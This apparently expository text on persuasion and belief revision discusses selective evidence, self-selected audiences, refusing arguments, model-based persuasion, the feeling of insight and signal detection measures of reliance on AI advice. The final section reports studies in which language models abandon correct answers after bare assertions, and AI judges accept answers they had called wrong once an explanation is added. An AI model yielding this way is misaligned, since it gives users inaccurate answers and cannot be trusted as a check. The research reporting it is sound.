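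Briggs argues that a Dutch book shows different things about people who violate conditionalization and people who violate Reflection. A person who violates conditionalization is incoherent, because her credences don't fit together. A person who violates Reflection only suspects that she will be incoherent later. Briggs calls this self-doubt, and there may be nothing wrong with it. If somebody is going to force LSQ on you, you ought to doubt your future self. You can also doubt your future self and still go to Persi. He will leave you slightly overconfident, but on average you will know far more about the coin than if you had stayed away.

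### Evidence that a speaker chose to show

A persuader can change people's minds by choosing which facts they see, without using drugs or exceptional eloquence. He can also reinterpret facts they already have. A listener who wants to respond correctly to a fact has to consider both the fact and the persuader's decision to show it.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides "above" and the other if the judge decides "below", and the judge knows this.

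Suppose the contestant who wants her to say "above" shows a 6-inch stick. The stick is longer than average, so it looks like weak evidence for his side. But if he would have shown the longest stick he had, then none of the other four is longer than 6 inches, and the average is very unlikely to be above 5. The table shows how much difference this makes, on the assumption that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. Before the judge sees a stick, the probability that the average is above 5 inches is 47%. (It is less than half because the average may be exactly 5.)

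| Stick shown | Probability of "above" if someone picked it at random | Probability of "above" if it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

Even an 8-inch stick barely changes the mind of a judge who expects to see the longest one. Psychologists use the term "weak evidence effect" for cases where an argument for a claim makes people believe it less. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. A juror may reasonably think that a prosecutor with a better case would have presented it.

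In their model, the listener works backwards from the speaker's choice of evidence. For each possible state of the world, she multiplies how likely she already thought it was by how likely the speaker would be to offer this evidence if it were true. A number, β, represents how strongly she thinks the speaker wants to persuade her. When β is zero, she expects him to pick any of the true facts with equal probability and takes his evidence at face value. As β grows, she expects him to choose the strongest evidence he has, and his evidence must be stronger to avoid backfiring.

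The researchers tested this on 723 people. Participants first imagined being the contestants and said which of five sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, each contestant would show. Two-thirds of them expected each contestant to choose his strongest stick. All participants then acted as judge and rated the answer on a scale where 50 meant undecided. When the first stick was weak evidence, one inch from the midpoint, those who expected the strongest stick moved away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7, while the others stayed at 50.1.

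Participants' expectations predicted whether weak evidence would backfire, as the model implies. But Barnett and colleagues did not assign the expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made. Their model also fitted the judgments only slightly better than a rival model in which people have a minimum standard for evidence and count anything below it against the claim.

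We can infer that stronger evidence is missing only if the speaker knows the facts and could have shown stronger evidence if there were any. If he has seen just one stick, a 6-inch stick is still mild evidence for his side. Similarly, a reference that praises only a student's handwriting is damning from her supervisor but not from someone who knows her only through letters. A clever speaker may also hold back his best evidence to seem impartial, and the researchers suspect that some participants expected this.

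A listener who changes her mind after hearing a motivated speaker should ask what he would have shown her if his claim were false. If he could have found something equally good, what he showed her is no evidence for the claim. A listener who never asks this is easy to move in either direction, because a diligent advocate can find apparent support for most disputed claims, true or false.

### Who stays to hear the argument

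Sometimes the audience selects itself. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this happens when people hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds, and those who find a round unconvincing stop listening. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of three rounds, and 70% of those who hear each round find it convincing. Then 700 go on to the second round, 490 to the third, and 343 end up believing the claim.

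Of the 490 people who have heard the whole case, 70% believe the claim. An advocate can truthfully report that most people who study the arguments accept them. But only 34% of the original 1,000 came to believe the claim. If the advocate had made all 1,000 listen to the end, probably about two-thirds would still have rejected at least one round.

The believers will also feel very secure in their position. Each sceptic dropped out at a round where 70% of the people who heard it disagreed with him. So each sceptic's objection will seem weak to most people who know the argument, even though most of the people who started have some objection.

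None of this is evidence against the claim. People who find quantum mechanics implausible probably don't become physicists, and physicists are still right about it. The people who study an argument longest may also understand it best. But an outsider can't tell from their agreement alone whether the arguments are good or whether the people they didn't convince left. A researcher who measured how persuasive the argument is only among people who stayed for the final round would conclude that it persuades 70% of its hearers, about twice the true share.

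### Refusing arguments one cannot refute

Some people respond to these dangers by refusing to be persuaded by certain arguments. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) and explains how he came to it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

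Alexander broke free by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, since the story of Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. The policy's name comes from "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for when animals and people stop trying to escape something unpleasant because their earlier attempts failed.

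He justifies it by arguing that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his earlier belief. This is the case where s_w and s_r are equal. His experience with the cranks also gave him a rough measure of how bad a judge he was, because if five incompatible theories each seem practically proven, at least four of the apparent proofs are wrong.

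But few people are quite that helpless. Suppose the professors are right about 95% of such questions, and that Alexander is 1.25 times as likely to find an argument against them convincing when they are wrong as when they are right. An argument that convinces him should then raise his credence that they are wrong from 5% to about 6%, so he loses almost nothing by ignoring it. If he were 5 times as likely, his credence should rise to 21%, and he would be ignoring a serious possibility. His policy is therefore a good approximation when his initial view is very probably right and he is a poor judge of the arguments against it. He has much less reason to keep his initial view if it had no better than even odds of being right.

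Alexander himself restricts it in roughly this way. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and refuses mainly in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks people who are easier to out-argue are wise to refuse much more widely, because otherwise politicians, crooked businessmen and charming partners could talk them into anything.

*When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that many laypeople may reject a conspiracy theory without being able to answer the arguments for it, if they know that it conflicts with testimony from a reliable source. Few people know enough about structural engineering to assess the claim that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, and nobody has the expertise to investigate every such theory. On this account, the layperson is justified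 because she has a good source on the other side, not because she is a poor judge of arguments. She is permitted to reject the theory but not obliged to, and she can lose that permission if strong contrary evidence turns up.

Some philosophers go further and argue that ignorance can make it reasonable to keep a belief despite an argument against it. An expert would probably notice a flaw in the argument if there were one, so if she finds none, she should take it seriously. An amateur would expect to find no flaw whether or not the argument was sound. Critics reply that this should not reassure him much, because he knows that he might have had to change his mind if he had become an expert. The amateur's failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence against his view, but it doesn't support the view either, so he still needs some other reason to hold it, such as what the experts think.

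Readers discussed an earlier version of Alexander's essay in *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. One distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it, and held that only people who accept arguments because they can't counter them are vulnerable to manipulators. Another observed that someone known to be persuadable attracts unsavoury characters. In terms of the switching formula, her advisers become less reliable because she is easy to persuade, so her record with honest advisers is a poor guide to how well she will do. A third reader described a selection effect. Sensible people rarely take up an unorthodox view without at least a good-sounding argument for it, so the unorthodox arguments people hear will tend to sound better than the orthodox ones, even if orthodoxy is usually right.

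Another reader thought that the policy merely restated Alexander's ignorance. Someone who knows too little about a subject to evaluate arguments about it can still learn how.

A person who refuses every argument also refuses the ones that would have corrected her. In the opening examples, if all the participants had refused to switch, they would have avoided 6 harmful switches on the harder question but missed 20 helpful ones. On the easier question, they would have avoided 9 harmful switches and missed 5 helpful ones. Refusing would have been the better policy only on the easier question, and someone who always refuses gives up the benefits of switching where her first judgments are poor and she needs those benefits most.

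Alexander has since stressed this drawback. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, published in his later newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, he objects to people who think it a mistake even to weigh the evidence for a conspiracy theory. As a teenager he believed in a lost Atlantis-like civilization, partly because of underwater rock formations that looked like pyramids. He went diving and saw them. The sceptics he read told him that only stupid or racist people believed in Atlantis, and that no historian did, but none of them explained the pyramids. He gave up the theory after about five years, when he had learned how natural processes can produce rocks that look man-made and noticed that the books on Atlantis contradicted one another about its location. He thinks an explanation would have saved him those years.

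That is one man's recollection, and he may be wrong about what would have convinced him. But in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues more generally that when people easily dismiss a conspiracy theory, either it was not aimed at people like them or they have a bias against it strong enough to make them reject a true theory as well. The second group are right about that theory, but they would have responded the same way if it had been true.

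Deferring to experts still requires judgment, since other people can misreport what the experts think. Alexander cites a newspaper article reporting that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which suggested that most opposed them. In the survey behind it, 19% opposed them and the rest were unsure or did not answer. He still advises people to trust experts over their own judgment as a first approximation. He adds that they can practise by working through the evidence on questions where the experts agree. If they reach a different answer, they can find out where they went wrong.

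When an argument seems overwhelming but has all the marks of a bad theory, Alexander suggests leaving the conflict unresolved. A person can admit that she has no answer to the argument and keep her old view for now, perhaps with less confidence, while she looks for the best evidence on the other side. This takes longer than accepting or dismissing the argument at once, and what he calls a knot in one's beliefs can be uncomfortable, but if she was wrong, she can still find out. Even in his original defence of refusing to be persuaded, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander was glad that some people never learn to refuse. They are more likely to fall for someone like Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false.

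## How explanations change judgments without adding facts

When Scott Alexander stopped believing in Atlantis, the geology he had learned was new to him, but he had already seen the pyramid-shaped rocks himself. Explanations often combine new information with a new way of looking at old information, and a listener who changes her mind may not know which one changed it.

### What an explanation can supply

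Suppose the club's treasurer sees that the balance has fallen for three months and concludes that members are leaving. A colleague who disagrees could tell her a fact she didn't know, such as that the bank has raised its charges. He could point out an inference she has missed, that lost members can't be the cause because her own records list as many subscriptions this year as last. Or he could offer a new reading of the figures, that the balance falls every summer because everyone pays in September. In each case, she may also feel that she finally understands the accounts.

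The clearest way to correct someone without adding facts is to point out an inference they missed. This can show that they made a mistake by their own standards, whereas a new fact can show that their judgment was false. For example, the adviser who explained why the blue card cannot break the rule told the participant nothing new about the cards, but gave her a step of reasoning she could check for herself.

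A new interpretation is harder to assess. The falling balance fits the summer lull, but it also fits a loss of members. If the treasurer was certain that members were leaving, her colleague has exposed an error, because the balance alone never justified certainty, but he hasn't shown that her conclusion was false. If she now becomes certain that the summer lull is the cause, she has repeated her mistake. The feeling of understanding may be what she notices most, but by itself it isn't evidence of any error.

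### Persuasion by interpretation

A lot of everyday persuasion consists of reinterpreting facts people already know. An estate agent tells buyers that houses in an area are expensive because of its schools, and a presidential candidate who has done badly in Iowa tells donors that Iowa doesn't matter. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses cases where the speaker and the hearer know the same data and the speaker can only propose an explanation of how the data came about.

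The hearer starts with credences over the possible states of the world, written μ0, and an account of her own, d. The persuader proposes another account, m. Each account assigns a probability to the data, h, in every possible state. She averages these probabilities, weighting each state by her credence in it, and adopts the persuader's account if

Pr(h | m, μ0) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ0)

She adopts it if it makes the data at least as probable as her own account does, and otherwise keeps her own. She then conditionalizes on the data, using the account she has chosen.

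In their main example, an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and his next three succeeded. She assumes, correctly in this example, that his chance of success is the same every time. She also assumes that this chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. A persuader who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur's chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups matter.

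| | Same chance throughout (true) | Chance changed after the second start-up (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the record | 1/60, or 1.7% | 1/12, or 8.3% |
| Forecast for the next start-up | 4/7, or 57% | 4/5, or 80% |

The forecasts follow from a standard formula. If every chance of success was equally likely beforehand, the probability of another success after S successes in K attempts is (S + 1)/(K + 2). The false account fits the record better because it splits it into two uniform runs. The two failures have a probability of 1/3 and the three successes have a probability of 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The investor therefore adopts the false account and raises her forecast from 57% to 80%. She has learned no new fact and has replaced a true account with a false one, but it may well seem to her that she had overlooked something.

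Persuaders can't induce just any belief in this way. In another example, Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in one only if he becomes at least 50% sure that it is good. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, which makes the probability of high returns 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%. When he sees a fund with high returns, his probability that it is good rises to 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so he doesn't invest.

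Suppose a broker tells Pat that all good funds have high returns and no bad funds do. If Pat believed this, he would be certain that the fund was good. But only 20% of funds are good, so her account gives high returns a probability of 20%. Pat's own account gives them 35%, which fits better, so he rejects hers. The broker does better if she admits that 18.75% of bad funds have high returns too. Her account then also gives high returns a probability of 35%, so Pat accepts it, puts the probability that the fund is good at 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and invests.

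The broker faces a trade-off between fit and movement. Under any account, Pat's new credence that the fund is good can't exceed his old credence divided by the probability of the data. To get him from 20% to 50%, the broker needs an account that gives high returns a probability of no more than 0.2/0.5 = 40%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam state the general result as

Fit = 1 / Movement

Here movement is the largest factor by which the hearer's credence in any state rises, and fit is the highest probability of the data under any account that leads to those credences. An account that makes the data look inevitable can't change her credences, because she would have seen the same data whichever state was true.

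The need to fit the known facts protects hearers from far-fetched stories. Nobody could persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James, because successful free throws would then have to be extremely rare, and fans know they are common. Hearers are much less protected when the true account fits badly. If results are largely random, as in financial markets, any particular run of results is improbable under the true account, and someone who has already seen the run can often find an account that fits it better. If the investor were willing to consider any account of the five start-ups, the persuader could raise her forecast to 99%.

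More data can make this worse, because a longer record gives a persuader more places to claim that something changed. Data constrains a persuader only if hearers will read it in just one way. If a presidential candidate is 29, nobody can reinterpret her age to make her eligible.

Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help the truth either. Hearers adopt the account that best fits the evidence, and that account tends to make the past look inevitable, so they learn little from it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that someone who wants a hearer to reach the right belief may do better with a false account that fits well and leads to that belief than with the true account. The change would help the hearer, but it wouldn't be a correction, because the account is false.

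The investor who accepts "this time is different" doesn't ask how plausible a change was before she saw the record, or how the persuader came to pick that particular change. Suppose she had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the entrepreneur's prospects would change once, and that the change was equally likely to come after any of his first four start-ups. If she weighed all these possibilities instead of choosing the one that best fits the record, her forecast would be about 61%, not 80%.

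Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach broadly the same conclusions for hearers who average the accounts they hear or who are more sceptical of biased speakers. But these hearers still rely on other people to think of the alternatives. People can allow for a speaker's choice of evidence, as the judges in the Stick Contest often did. They may find it harder to allow for a speaker's choice of interpretation, because it is easier to imagine the longest of five sticks than every story someone could tell about five start-ups.

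### An experiment with advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested this theory on people. Participants played either investors or advisers, and both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that it had one yearly chance of success before the change and another after it. Investors estimated the chance under the new chief executive and earned more for being accurate.

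The adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after it. Only the last affected his earnings, so the other two served as an explanation for it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. The investor did not know which kind of adviser he had.

Barron and Fries illustrate how an adviser might cheat. In their example, a company changed its chief executive after year 6, and its chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate claims instead that the change came after year 3 and that the chance rose from 33% to 72%. He credits some of the old chief executive's good years to the new one and lowers the old one's figure so that the story still fits the company's record.

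Investors gave higher estimates when their advisers wanted high ones than when their advisers wanted low ones. Both groups ended up further from the truth than investors whose advisers wanted accuracy. This happened even when investors knew their advisers had seen only the same ten results as they had. Those advisers had no private information to pass on, so they could only have changed how the investors read the results.

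Investors were also less likely to believe a story when the researchers made it fit the results less well. Advisers seemed to anticipate this, since those competing with a better-fitting story made their own fit better and exaggerated less.

In one round, investors saw the true process next to a story that an adviser had made up, and had to say which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. That is about the rate expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that they ignored the results. The story that best fits the results sets the chance of success in each period equal to the share of successes in that period, and with only ten results, those shares will seldom match the true chances. An adviser who aims for a good fit can therefore often make up a story that fits the results at least as well as the truth does, and fit is the only test that an investor can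 easily apply.

Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the set-up, and none of them brought the average investor closer to the truth. But their experiment reduces an explanation to two numbers, so it leaves out most of what makes real stories appealing.

### The feeling of understanding

The hearers in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory compare two accounts, but people may not do even that if the account they have just heard seems clear enough. The philosopher Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people commonly keep thinking about something while they feel confused and stop when it feels clear. They need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough, because nobody has time to investigate every question fully.

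Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that goes with understanding, not understanding itself. The feeling is useful only if it is separable from understanding, because to establish that she fully understood something, a person would need to carry out the long investigation she is trying to avoid.

Manipulators can exploit this. When people come to understand something, they see how scattered facts fit together, and afterwards they can easily sort new cases, explain them and pass the explanation on. A manipulator can design a set of ideas to produce the same experiences, for example by tracing everything to a single cause. He has an advantage over honest thinkers because he can simplify without worrying about accuracy. His ideas don't have to survive a thorough investigation either, if they seem so clear that people don't investigate them.

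Nguyen's main example is conspiracy theories in which one hidden enemy explains all disagreement. He quotes a flat-Earth believer: "You feel like you've got a better handle on life and the universe." This feeling of clarity can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. The Human Development Index reduces a country's quality of life to one number, and a ranking of these numbers may make people feel they understand more than they do.

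Another philosopher, J. D. Trout, thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by its predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community working over generations, but not someone who has to decide how to vote. Nguyen presents his own view as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. If he is right, someone who has just seen her mistake and someone who has just accepted a neat falsehood may feel the same clarity, and neither will check further.

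Psychologists have tested a small part of this by giving people a moment of insight unrelated to whether a claim is true. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, asked 300 people to rate the truth of factual statements, some of which contained a scrambled word. People rated statements as truer if they had unscrambled the word, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest when they reported an "aha" moment.

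Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, then tested claims that are hard to prove. Participants saw claims such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" and had 15 seconds to unscramble the last word (here, "illusion"). They then rated each claim from 1, definitely false, to 12, definitely true. The average rating was 7.21 when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not, and a second sample gave 7.34 and 6.52. These differences are small. Participants also reported their aha moments only after rating the claims, so they may have been more likely to report one for a claim they liked.

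A further experiment partly addresses that worry, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. People who solved an anagram as part of the claim rated it 6.94 on average. Those who solved the anagram separately, and saw the claim ten seconds later, rated it 5.98, about the same as people who rated the claims before solving any anagram. The researchers conclude that the insight has to come at the same time as the claim to raise its rating. But only the first group saw the unfinished claim while solving the anagram, so they may have found it truer partly because they had completed it themselves.

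### Explaining a claim and coming to believe it

Explaining a claim can also persuade the person who explains it. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain why something might be true, or imagine that it was, became more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that, to do the task, they temporarily assume the claim is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, at the expense of alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should have the same effect, even if they don't have to explain it.

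Reading someone else's explanation also raises confidence in a claim. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023), 130 people read five claims, one of which was that the Black Death ended mainly because of quarantines. Average confidence was 58.9 out of 100 among those who read only the claims, and 70.0 among those who also read explanations. The explanation about the Black Death described how people stayed at home or fled to the country, but offered no evidence that this had ended the plague.

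In their second experiment, a speaker made the claims in conversation, and participants rated both their confidence in the claim and the speaker's reliability. They rated his reliability at 45.0 when he gave no explanation and 58.4 when he gave one. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 90% of the explanation's effect on confidence in the claim. That figure may be too high, because the same people gave both ratings one after the other. Still, it suggests that listeners treat an explanation partly as a sign that the speaker knows what he is talking about. In a later experiment, Tešić and Hahn varied the speaker's reliability themselves and found that an explanation made more difference when it came from a less reliable speaker.

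People who have an explanation for a claim may keep believing it after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and how each had chosen between risky and cautious options in a set of dilemmas. The successful firefighter preferred risk in the version given to half the students and caution in the version given to the rest. Some students wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told some of the students that both firefighters were invented, and asked what the students themselves believed.

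The table shows results from the second experiment, which had ten students in each group. The students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in new dilemmas. The numbers are differences in percentage points, and a positive number means the students expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option more often.

| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
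|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After students learned that the cases were fictitious, a little under half of the gap remained among those who had not written an explanation, and more than four-fifths remained among those who had. On one of the other two measures, the extra effect of explaining was too small to be statistically reliable, although the combined measure showed it clearly. The experiment had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth, so the students who explained the pattern may have held on to their belief more firmly, or may just have believed it more strongly before they learned the truth.

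The students had understood what the researchers told them. One who had read about the successful risk-taker warned that the study would fail because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Anderson and his colleagues do not think that such persistence is always unreasonable. An invented case can remind someone of a real consideration, for instance that a firefighter sometimes has to enter a burning building to save the people inside, and this remains true even if the case is fiction. But other students had thought just as readily of the firefighter who weighs the dangers before he acts. The two groups moved in opposite directions because of invented cases, so they can't both have moved towards the truth.

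A person's new judgment may therefore outlast the reasons that produced it, and its persistence doesn't show that it was a correction. According to *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, research on these effects suggests that people's beliefs depend partly on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. If so, someone who wants to undo a false impression should withdraw the evidence and also offer a rival explanation.

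### When a good explanation is a sign of truth

People also have good reason to let explanations persuade them. Tešić and Hahn repeat van Fraassen's example of leaving cheese in the basement overnight and finding only crumbs and a small hole in the wall the next morning. You conclude that you have a mouse. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and it would be unreasonable to reject it just because the mouse explains everything so neatly. You already know that mice live in houses and eat cheese, the obvious alternatives are worse explanations, and nobody selected the evidence to persuade you.

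Ideas that come with a feeling of insight are often right as well. *The Eureka Heuristic*, by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, reviews experiments in which solutions that came with this feeling were more likely to be correct than those that did not. In one, participants squeezed a grip sensor as soon as they felt an insight coming, and stronger squeezes tended to accompany correct solutions. The paper suggests that the feeling partly reflects how well an idea agrees with everything the person knows, including what she isn't consciously considering. If so, the feeling is only as reliable as her knowledge. An expert's feeling of insight deserves some weight, but a novice's may only show that an idea agrees with her misconceptions.

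Wrong answers produce the feeling of insight too. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers reliably caused false insights by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them anagrams that looked like words related to it. False insights felt weaker than true ones, both there and in *What about False Insights?*, but that difference is of limited use to someone judging a single insight with nothing to compare it to.

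The subject also matters. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers recorded their most creative idea each day. Over six months, the writers' creativity ratings for ideas that had come with an aha moment fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while the physicists' ratings rose from 3.98 to 4.45. The researchers chose physics because its problems tend to have one checkable answer, and writing because many answers will do. Participants rated their own ideas for creativity, not truth, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations.

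Nguyen cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach of a related habit, believing claims that are easy to take in. They conclude that the habit works well for people who meet more true claims than false ones, and works better as the proportion of true claims rises. People can also unlearn it when they discover that it has misled them. An engineer whose bridges fall down will find out that her theory was wrong, however clear it seemed. Somebody with a clear but mistaken theory of morality may never get such a signal, and Nguyen expects manipulators to prefer topics like this, where errors are hard to discover.

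An explanation's appeal, like an argument's, is evidence for a claim only if true claims tend to have more appealing explanations than false ones. True claims probably often do when people explain things to understand them and drop the explanations that fail, but much less often when a speaker has chosen the conclusion in advance.

An explanation also deserves more trust if it fits facts that its author had not seen. The investor could wait for the entrepreneur's sixth start-up. The persuader puts the probability of success at 80% and she puts it at 57%, so a success would favour his account over hers by only 1.4 to 1, while a failure would favour hers by about 2 to 1. One more result is weak evidence, but the persuader couldn't have chosen his account to fit it, as long as she doesn't let him revise it afterwards.

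## Measuring correction where the right answer is known

When researchers know the right answer to every question, they can sort participants into the four histories and count how many switches helped and how many did harm. Many experiments on AI advice instead report a single total, such as how often people changed their answers, how often they ended up agreeing with the AI, or how many of their final answers were right. Any of these totals can be high even when the advice has corrected hardly anyone.

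### What the totals leave out

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured persuasion in language models. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then received a message in favour of a different answer. The researchers picked the cases so that about half of the first answers were right, and when a first answer was wrong, the message favoured the correct answer. The most persuasive message simply asserted what the answer should be. On average, the models accepted it 84.5% of the time, giving up 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones. A drier message, which named the other option and asked the model to assess it, succeeded 24.1% of the time, with the models giving up 31.7% of their wrong answers and 16.4% of their right ones.

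If half of the first answers were right, the switching formula gives a 55% chance that a model's first answer was wrong if it switched after the assertion, and a 66% chance if it switched after the drier message. So a switch was weaker evidence of an error when the message was more persuasive. Kim and Khashabi also subtract the harmful rate from the helpful one and call the result a "correction rate", although it counts helpful switches made for any reason. This rate was 17.1 points for the assertion. It was highest, at 24.6 points, when the models had to choose between the two answers shown side by side, although they chose the other answer only 43.6% of the time in that setup.

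Final agreement is also misleading, because a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI on 80 of 100 questions may have agreed on 78 of them before she saw its answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports the overall share of agreement separately from the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer when they first disagreed with it. Researchers need each person's first answers to calculate the switch fraction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to collect them. With first answers, researchers can work out how well someone could have done by optimally combining her own information with the AI's, and compare this with how she did.

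Average accuracy can barely change while judges become much worse at catching errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues had 14 AI models judge whether answers to questions about images were correct, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. A plain explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%. It also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. When a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation came with it, and 10% of the time when the explanation contained only generic filler.

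People can also score high on accuracy just by agreeing with a good adviser. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, someone who accepts every answer will be 90% accurate without ever detecting an error. To avoid this, they sort the model's answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the reasoning. They then measure how often the rater judges correctly with the reasoning in each group, and average the four rates equally. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as someone who guesses.

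### Discrimination and readiness to yield

An explanation can change how well people tell good advice from bad, and it can also change how readily they accept advice of any kind. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signals from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to cases where the AI disagrees with a person's first answer. Accepting right advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm.

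Suppose every piece of opposing advice seems convincing to her to some degree. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. She accepts anything above a certain threshold. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average for right advice and the average for wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are

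d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is zero, she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that she leans towards keeping her own answer, and a negative c that she leans towards yielding.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports the numbers needed for this calculation. The researchers asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the photographs. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI's suggestion, similar photographs from its training data, or both. The table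 gives the reported rates and the values of d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Accepted right advice (hits) | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice (false alarms) | d′ | c | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 11.2% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 7.2 points |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 16.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 4.1 points |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 7.3 points |
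| Both | 50.4% | 27.3% | 0.61 | 0.30 | 5.5 points |

For the group without explanations, z(0.411) is −0.225 and z(0.112) is −1.216. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 0.99, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.72.

People who saw similar examples gained almost exactly as much accuracy as people who saw no explanation. They accepted more right advice, but they also gave up nearly twice as large a share of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Their c was lower, which means they yielded more readily, and their d′ was no better. The differences in d′ may be due to chance, since they come from group averages and Casolin and colleagues did not test them. The researchers did test how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice. People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, did so less often than people who saw no explanation.

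d′ compares people's responses to right and wrong advice after a disagreement has occurred, so unlike the ratio in the switching formula, it doesn't rise just because the adviser is usually right. The best criterion does depend on how often the adviser is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by yielding more often, even without getting any better at telling when the AI was wrong.

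The formulas don't work when someone accepts all or none of the right advice, or all or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite. This often happens in short experiments. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of opportunities, so a person who accepted right advice four times out of four gets a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.9.

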